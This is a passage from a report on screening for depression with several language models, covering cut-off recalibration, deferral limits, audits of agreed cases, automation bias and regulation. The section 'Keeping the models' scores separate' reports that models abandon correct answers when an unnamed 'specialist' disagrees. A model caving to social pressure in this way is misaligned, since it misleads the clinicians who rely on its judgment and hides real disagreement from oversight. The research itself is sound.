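Most of the disagreement in Lin's study came from raters that scored everyone too high or too low, so correcting those offsets could make a decision-based rule much more practical. Lin tested this by randomly choosing 40 participants and using their PHQ-8 totals as labels. Lin used the labels to select raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 and to give each selected rater a new cut-off. These raters then made decisions about the remaining 149 participants, whose labels Lin used only to check the results.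 The table shows averages over 200 random choices of the 40 participants.

| How the new cut-off was set | Disagreement between two raters | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (cut-off of 10) | 40% | 61% | 83% | 67% |
| Subtract the rater's average offset | 18% | 75% | 39% | 92% |
| Predict the PHQ-8 total by linear regression | 16% | 75% | 42% | 91% |
| Predict a positive PHQ-8 by logistic regression | 17% | 75% | 45% | 89% |
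| Flag the same share as the PHQ-8 did | 20% | 75% | 56% | 84% |
| Keep at least 80% of the labelled positives | 27% | 68% | 78% | 68% |

*Sensitivity and specificity are medians across raters.*

Matching the share of people flagged raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and cut disagreement from 40% to 20%. The results were similar in the new interviews, where accuracy rose from 59% to 75% and disagreement fell from 40% to 21%. This is a large improvement for 40 questionnaires. However, the analysis is exploratory because Lin added it after seeing the main results.

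About 30% of the participants had a positive PHQ-8, so a program that flagged nobody would have classified about 70% of them correctly. Accuracy after recalibration was only five percentage points higher.

Linear regression reduced disagreement further, to 16%, but missed more cases. In a group of 100 people with 30 positives, the typical rater would miss about 17 of the 30 with linear regression, compared with 13 when matching the share flagged. Keeping at least 80% of the labelled positives would cut the number missed to about 7, but it would wrongly flag about 22 people, compared with 6 under linear regression, and two raters would disagree more often.

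Regression has this effect because it pulls uncertain predictions towards the average, which was below the cut-off of 10. Fewer people then reach the cut-off, so raters have fewer chances to disagree. Raters that flag nobody would agree perfectly but miss everyone with depression. A service therefore has to decide how many missed cases it can tolerate before looking for the method with the least disagreement.

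More labels would not have removed the remaining disagreement, because a new cut-off normally does not change how each rater ranks people. With the share-matching method, disagreement was 22% with 20 labelled people and 20% with 80.

### Limits fitted to local cases

After recalibration, a service still has to decide how much disagreement between the models should send a case to a reviewer. With labelled cases, it can try several limits and calculate, for each one, the share of cases the software decides (coverage) and the error rate among those cases. Plotting one against the other shows how much accuracy the service gains by reviewing more cases. To choose a limit, the service also has to decide how bad a missed case is compared with an extra review. This method assumes that the labels are correct and that future patients will resemble the labelled ones.

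Lin's results illustrate the calculation. After matching the share of participants flagged, Lin let the majority of raters decide, either for everyone or only when at least 80% or 90% of them agreed. Lin did not assign costs, and notes that the comparison is not a clinical policy without them. In the table, a review and a false alarm each cost 1, because a clinician has to assess the person in either case. The numbers of people are approximate, calculated from Lin's percentages for 149 participants.

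| Software decides | Coverage | Error among decided cases | Missed cases | False alarms | Reviews | Total cost if a missed case costs 2 | Total cost if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 100% | 22% | 19 | 12 | 0 | 50 | 202 |
| If at least 80% agree | 71% | 14% | 11 | 4 | 43 | 69 | 157 |
| If at least 90% agree | 56% | 10% | 6 | 2 | 66 | 80 | 128 |
| No cases | 0% | – | 0 | 0 | 149 | 149 | 149 |

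If a missed case is twice as bad as a review, the best policy is to let the software decide every case. If it is ten times as bad, the 90% rule is best. Above about 14 times, reviewing everyone is best. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of review because they assume that reviewers never make mistakes.

The error rate falls by more than half between the first row and the third, but the software misses 42% of the positive cases it decides at full coverage and 45% under the 90% rule. The error rate alone is therefore too optimistic, and missed cases should be plotted as a separate curve.

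Small changes in the weights given to missed cases and false alarms can also reverse the choice. Yang and colleagues projected how a conventional machine-learning model that used questionnaire scores would perform on 1,000 students. Lowering its probability threshold from 0.5 to 0.174 reduced missed cases from 205 to 34 but raised false alarms from 17 to 303. The higher threshold is better if both kinds of error count equally, but the lower one is better if a missed case counts twice as much as a false alarm. A clinic should agree on the weights before it sees the curve, or it may choose them to justify the limit it already prefers.

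Without labels, a developer can plot a similar curve for stability but not for error, and a decision that never changes between runs can still be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' repeated runs of GPT-5.4 mini, reviewing the 7.8% of students whose median probability was closest to the threshold would have caught 31% of the decisions that changed between runs. Catching 90% would have required reviewing 33.7% of all students.

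A limit fitted to labelled cases can also work less well on later ones. Yang and colleagues used data from 391 first-year students to choose a new threshold for the same model. Among second-year students, the model's macro-F1 was 0.70 with that threshold and 0.73 with the original 0.5. Positive screens were also more common in the second year (24%) than in the first (16%). A clinic therefore needs to test its limit on labelled cases that it did not use to choose the limit.

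Forty labelled people may be enough to reset a cut-off, but they are too few to measure how many cases the software misses. If 12 of them are positive and the software misses three, the miss rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 53%. A clinic that wants to limit missed cases needs a labelled sample with many more positive cases.

### A procedure for a clinic

A clinic could combine these methods as follows:

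1. Fix the whole system, including the model versions, prompts, answer format, scoring rule and transcription software. Give the models a separate answer for symptoms that nobody discussed, and add up the item scores with ordinary code.
2. Ask a representative group of the clinic's own patients to complete the questionnaire. Where possible, give some of them a diagnostic interview too. Use some of these patients to set the limits and keep the rest for testing.
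3. Agree with clinicians on the highest acceptable share of missed cases and on the relative costs of a missed case, a false alarm and a review.
4. Reset each model's cut-off, and reject any method that misses too many cases, however well the models then agree.
5. Send every patient with a score above 0 for suicidal thoughts from any model to a clinician. If nobody discussed the subject, have someone ask.
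6. For everyone else, try several limits based on whether the models' decisions differ and how close the totals are to the cut-off. Plot coverage against missed cases and overall error, then choose the cheapest limit that meets the standard from step 3 and that staff have time to support.
7. Test the chosen limit on the patients kept aside, and report missed cases, false alarms and disagreement separately.
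8. Repeat the procedure whenever a model, prompt or any other part of the system changes, or when the service starts seeing a different group of patients.

Lin recommends treating any such change as a new instrument. The new interviews had a different interviewer and different transcripts, and the offsets measured in the original interviews transferred poorly to them. In the new group, 34% of participants had a positive PHQ-8, but the typical rater flagged only 23% after Lin subtracted those offsets. Cut-offs that matched the share flagged in the original interviews transferred better, with 37% flagged.

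Results may also change even when the clinic has changed nothing. When Yang and colleagues compared results from April and August 2026, the decisions matched for 96.8% of students with the GPT model and 98.3% with the Gemini model. Some of the differences were probably ordinary variation between runs. A clinic can watch for larger changes by rescoring the same set of transcripts every few months.

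## What low agreement asks of human reviewers

A service that sets a limit for acceptable disagreement must also decide what to do when the models exceed it. A clinician can review the item, or someone can ask the person directly. The service can also stop automated scoring of that item, hand the whole case to a human reviewer or withdraw the system. The best choice depends on whether the models disagree about one answer, one question, one person or nearly everything.

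### Matching the response to the pattern

A grid of the spreads makes the pattern easy to see. In this made-up example, four models score four symptoms for four people, and the limit is a standard deviation of 0.5:

| | Low mood | Sleep | Appetite | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Person B | 0 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Person C | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.87 |
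| Person D | 0.43 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |

Appetite is over the limit for everyone, and every item is over the limit for person C. Person B has a separate problem with sleep.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One item for one person | An unclear or missing answer, or a misreading | Review the item, then ask the person if the transcript does not settle it |
| One item for most people | An unclear scoring rule, or a symptom that conversations rarely cover | Rewrite the rule, or stop scoring the item automatically |
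| Many items for one person | A short, vague or guarded conversation | Defer the whole case |
| Many items for most people | Unsuitable models, prompts or interviews | Withdraw the system |

A reviewer checking person B's sleep scores should start with the transcript passages the models based them on. Rereading the transcript is enough if one model counted a relative's insomnia as person B's, but if nobody discussed sleep, someone has to ask person B about it.

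Reviewing appetite case by case would waste clinicians' time, because the same problem would keep coming back. If a clearer rule does not reduce the spread, the service should stop scoring appetite automatically and ask everyone the questionnaire's own appetite question instead. Leaving the item out of the total would have the same effect as scoring it 0.

Reassessing person C from scratch is probably quicker than settling each item separately. The person can fill in the PHQ-9, which has only nine questions, or see a clinician. Until then, the service should record the case as undecided, because any deferred case recorded as negative could be a missed case.

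If most items are over the limit for most people, the service would do better to give everyone the questionnaire. Comparing what the model and the questionnaire each contribute is useful even when agreement is acceptable. Lin found that 40 completed questionnaires alone estimated the share of people with a positive PHQ-8 almost as precisely as the same 40 combined with a model's ratings of everyone.

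### Any sign of suicidal thoughts

Regardless of how well the models agree, a clinician should speak promptly to anyone whom a model scores above 0 for suicidal thoughts, or who says anything else that suggests a risk. The case should not wait in the ordinary review queue. A reviewer should not close it because the remark seems harmless on rereading the transcript, since only a conversation with the person can establish what they meant.

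Unanimous scores of 0 do not rule out a risk, particularly if the software never raised the subject. *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* lists failure to detect suicidality among the clinical risks of using AI for triage. It recommends that clinicians actively confirm or edit any output with clinical consequences, and that software include clear escalation pathways. A screening service therefore needs to decide in advance who responds to a warning, how quickly, and what they do if they can't reach the person. Someone must be available to respond whenever people can use the software, including at night.

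### Who ends up in the review queue

Lin's deferral analysis gives an idea of how many people a clinic would have to review. When 80% of the recalibrated raters had to agree, the software decided 71% of the 149 cases and left the other 29% for human review. It was right on 86% of the cases it decided, compared with 78% when the majority decided every case.

Lin's percentages give the following approximate numbers of people:

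| | Positive PHQ-8 | Negative PHQ-8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags them | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| Software does not flag them | 11 | 78 | 89 |
| Sent to a reviewer | 21 | 22 | 43 |
| Total | 45 | 104 | 149 |

The queue for human review contains 43 people, about half of whom have a positive PHQ-8. The rule defers 47% of people with a positive PHQ-8 to reviewers, but only 21% of those with a negative one.

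This imbalance also makes the rise in accuracy less impressive. A program that flagged nobody would be correct for 70% of all 149 people and 77% of the 106 whose cases the software decided. The models' majority vote beats that program by about eight percentage points without deferral and about nine with it.

Deferral helps only if someone reviews the queue:

| Policy | People with a positive PHQ-8 identified, out of 45 |
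|---|---|
| The majority decides every case | 26 |
| Defer 43 people and review them all | 34 |
| Defer 43 people and review nobody | 13 |

*The second row assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes.*

A clinic that adopted the 80% rule without enough staff would identify half as many people as one that let the software decide everything. Even with a full review, the clinic would miss 11 of the 45, because the raters agreed that those 11 did not need further assessment.

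A single rater achieved much of the same improvement. Its accuracy rose from 75% on everyone to 83% on the cases that the 80% rule kept, and to 82% when it instead deferred up to the same number of people, choosing those closest to its own cut-off. Most of the gain therefore came from leaving out difficult cases. Agreement between raters still had some advantage in sensitivity, which was 54% for a single rater under the 80% rule and 48% when it deferred its own closest calls.

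In the 86 new interviews, the 80% rule raised the majority's accuracy from 80% to 89%. Sensitivity was 70% among the people whose cases the software decided, compared with 65% for everyone. In the original interviews, it had been slightly lower after deferral, at 56% compared with 58%. The new group was small, though, with only about nine positive cases left for the software to decide.

A clinic with four models cannot copy this rule exactly. Lin's analysis used an average of 538 raters, so about a hundred could disagree and the 80% threshold would still be met. Three out of four models is only 75%, so an 80% rule requires all four to agree. Among Lin's raters, requiring unanimity left fewer than 3% of cases to the software.

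### Auditing the cases on which models agree

Reviewers who checked only the disputed cases would never find the 11 people whom the raters agreed not to flag. The clinic would also get a misleading impression of its performance, because it would see only the errors corrected in the disputed cases. It therefore needs to check a random sample of agreed cases as well.

The sample should come mainly from people the models agree are negative, because nobody would normally contact them again. Those who screen positive are due for further assessment, which should uncover false alarms anyway.

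The size of the sample depends on the error rate that the clinic wants to detect. If a share p of agreed negatives are wrong, the chance that n random reviews include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that probability must be no more than 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Agreed negatives that are wrong | Reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 12% | 24 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
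| 1% | 299 |

In Lin's data, 11 of the 89 agreed negatives (about 12%) were wrong, so reviewing 24 of them would very probably find at least one error. An audit has to be larger where depression is less common. In the earlier example of two models whose errors had a correlation of 0.4, 10% of people had the condition, as did 1.6% of those neither model flagged. A clinic would need to review 186 of the unflagged people to be 95% sure of finding at least one missed case.

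The same table helps to interpret an audit that finds no errors. If 59 random reviews turn up none, the clinic can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, but it cannot rule out a rate of 3%. Measuring an error rate takes more reviews than detecting a problem. A clinic would need about 160 reviews to estimate a rate of around 12% to within five percentage points.

Reviewers should check these cases against new information, for example by asking the person to complete the PHQ-9 or interviewing them. If the models all missed a symptom because nobody mentioned it, a reviewer who reads the same transcript will miss it too. Even a good audit is a poor safeguard against rare, serious errors. If the models miss suicidal thoughts in 1% of agreed negatives, the clinic could easily review 100 people without finding a missed case, which is another reason to ask everyone directly about suicidal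 thoughts.

### Using disagreement to improve the scoring rules

Disputed cases can also help a clinic improve its instructions. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested this with transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Two education experts had written a first set of instructions for sorting tutors' remarks into 29 types, such as different ways of helping a student. Six models from different companies applied these instructions to 6,595 remarks, and the researchers measured their disagreement with normalised entropy:

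D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here p is the share of models choosing a category, n is the number of models, and the sum covers every category that at least one model chose. D is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when they all differ. D suits unordered categories but would be a poor choice for depression items, because it ignores how far apart the scores are. Four models that give scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1 have a D of 0.5, and so do four that give 0, 0, 3 and 3.

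The researchers then selected 120 disputed remarks that covered many of the distinctions that were difficult for the models. Each expert classified 60 of them without seeing the models' answers and explained every decision, which took just under three hours on average. Another model used the explanations to rewrite the instructions, and the six models applied the new version to 4,032 other remarks.

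| Instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First version | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by a model alone | 53.1% |
| Rewritten by a model, then edited by the experts | 52.0–53.7% |
| Rewritten from the experts' answers to questions | 55.2–60.5% |
| Rewritten from the experts' explained decisions | 64.9% |
| The experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |

The experts helped when they judged real cases, but almost not at all when they edited a model's proposals. A clinic could similarly have clinicians score the most disputed items and explain their scores, then use the explanations to clarify the rules. This would be particularly helpful for items like appetite in the grid above.

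The comparison between three hours and six months is too generous, though. The experts had already spent those six months learning the material, and they had supplied the answers used to measure accuracy. The study did not have experts explain randomly chosen cases, so the improvement might have come more from the explanations than from the choice of disputed cases. He and colleagues did find that the models were less accurate on remarks they disagreed about, which makes those remarks a reasonable place to start.

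### Keeping the models' scores separate

Showing the models one another's scores and asking them to reconsider may shorten a clinic's queue, but it may also make the models less accurate. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with a passage containing the evidence. (This is Mingfeng Lin, not the Lin who wrote the depression study.) After a model answered, they told it that another assistant, a specialist in the field, disagreed, but gave no reasons for the disagreement. All five models became less accurate, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

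Whether reconsidering helps depends on which answers a model changes. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, h the share of right answers the model abandons, and b the share of wrong answers it corrects, then:

Change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

Accuracy improves only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the share of answers that were right at first, b is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and h is the share of right answers it abandons. A model that starts with 90% of its answers right must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. In a test where the specialist also gave an argument, GPT-4o mini corrected 70% of its wrong answers and abandoned 27.7% of its right ones. Because 91.8% of its answers had been right at first, its accuracy fell by 19.7 percentage points.

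Three of the four newer models also lost accuracy when a specialist disagreed without giving reasons. GPT-5.6 Terra lost 8.8 points and Grok 4.5 lost 4.8. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which rarely changed its answer.

These losses probably overstate what would happen in a real panel. The specialist in the experiment always disagreed, whether the model was right or wrong, so the disagreement contained no information. When two equally accurate models disagree on a yes-or-no decision, each is right half the time, so a is 0.5 and the break-even ratio is 1. Accuracy would then improve if wrong answers were changed even slightly more often than right ones.

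The stronger objection to letting the models see one another's scores is that the clinic could no longer rely on disagreement as a warning. A small spread might then mean only that one model had changed its score to match the others. A model may also change its answer for a bad reason. When the arguments were identical, calling the other assistant a specialist made three of the models tested change their answers more often, by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points. Tang and Lin found that telling models to change an answer only if the evidence supported it reduced harmful changes, but this helped less when the other assistant gave an argument.

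A service can combine models' independent judgments by majority vote, although the vote is not always better than the best model. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, had three models judge whether chatbot replies were safe for users with symptoms of psychosis. Agreement with the human consensus was a kappa of 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.74 for the majority vote. The other two models scored 0.68 and 0.56, so their votes added little. But a service without labels would not know which model was best, and a vote would at least protect it from choosing the worst.

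### How scores influence the reviewer

Reviewers are a useful safeguard only if they are willing to overrule the software. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two errors that clinicians can make because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated suggestions too much. They may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or fail to act because the software did not prompt them. In screening, the second error is the one to expect when the models agree that someone is well.

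The effect can be large even among experienced clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have led the radiologists to trust the later ones. Reviewers who see long runs of correct screening results could come to trust later results in the same way.

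A study closer to mental health found a smaller difference. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, participants using a decision-support tool diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence did not follow the tool's accuracy.

Supporting evidence can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a model's help. Physicians who had been right kept their own answer 92% of the time when the model gave wrong advice without a citation, but only 35% of the time when the wrong advice came with one. The questions with citations may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large. Quotations from a transcript help a reviewer find the relevant passage, so a clinic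 should still show them, along with enough of the conversation to check what the person meant.

Showing several models' scores does not reliably solve the problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system. Some participants also saw the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. The researchers set the advice to be right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed.

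| | Only the overall advice shown | Separate assessments also shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overruled when the assessments agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Wrong advice overruled when they disagreed | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing that the assessments agreed made people less likely to catch an error, while seeing them disagree made almost no difference. People also followed correct advice more often when they saw agreement, so their overall accuracy on those cases rose by 3.8 percentage points. That gain may make showing agreement worthwhile for routine decisions, but showing it defeats the purpose of an audit, where the reviewer's job is to find errors.

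Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, did find a benefit from a small panel. They had people predict strangers' incomes, reoffending and dating choices with one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. Three advisers made people more accurate than one did on two of the three tasks, and five brought no further gain. People were much more willing to stick with their own answer when a single adviser dissented. On the income task, people who had started with the right answer kept it 60% of the time when two of the three advisers were wrong, but only 21% of the time when all three were. When five advisers split three to two, accuracy did not improve significantly on any task.

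Both experiments give a clinic good reason to have reviewers score a case before they see the models' scores, although neither involved clinicians and the advisers in the second were simple statistical models with explanations written by GPT-4o. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants gave in to unanimous advice even though they had answered first, so the clinic should keep the reviewer's first score on record. For audited cases, it should hide the models' scores until the reviewer has finished. It can also mix these cases into the ordinary queue without labels, so reviewers do not know whether the models agreed.

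### Legal requirements for human review

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed rules on human oversight. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device, as EU law generally requires for software that informs a diagnosis. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them. Developers must also help these people stay aware of automation bias. The article does not specify how many screening decisions a person must check.

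In late 2026, these duties did not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until August 2028 at the latest.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not set a specific rule for generative AI in mental health. Its advisory committee discussed the subject on 6 November 2025, and the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists software intended to diagnose a psychiatric condition among the devices under discussion. By then, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition. The FDA's background paper for the meeting states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. In *Paranoid Android*, an analysis of the meeting, the law firm AGG expects the agency to focus on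 evidence, clear labelling, safeguards for people in crisis and monitoring after release.

Some software for clinicians falls outside the FDA's device rules. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. A depression score with no explanation would be unlikely to meet that condition, and software that reports directly to patients does not qualify. Boubker reports in *Digital health policy* that the FDA updated its guidance on this kind of software on 6 January 2026.

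State laws on AI therapy vary. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as of 10 November. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) lists six states with laws on AI therapy or mental health chatbots, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. The lists differ partly because Moen included only laws whose official text he could read.

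A ban on therapy chatbots may not cover screening. Illinois's law comes closer to covering it than most, because it prohibits licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions or mental states in therapy. That wording could well include an automated depression score, even if a clinician reviews it.

California's Senate Bill 903 would have explicitly required a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice, as So (2026) reported in August in *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*. The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026) reports that the governor vetoed it but signed another bill, AB 1979. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), so a service that operates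 in several states will need to check each state's rules regularly.
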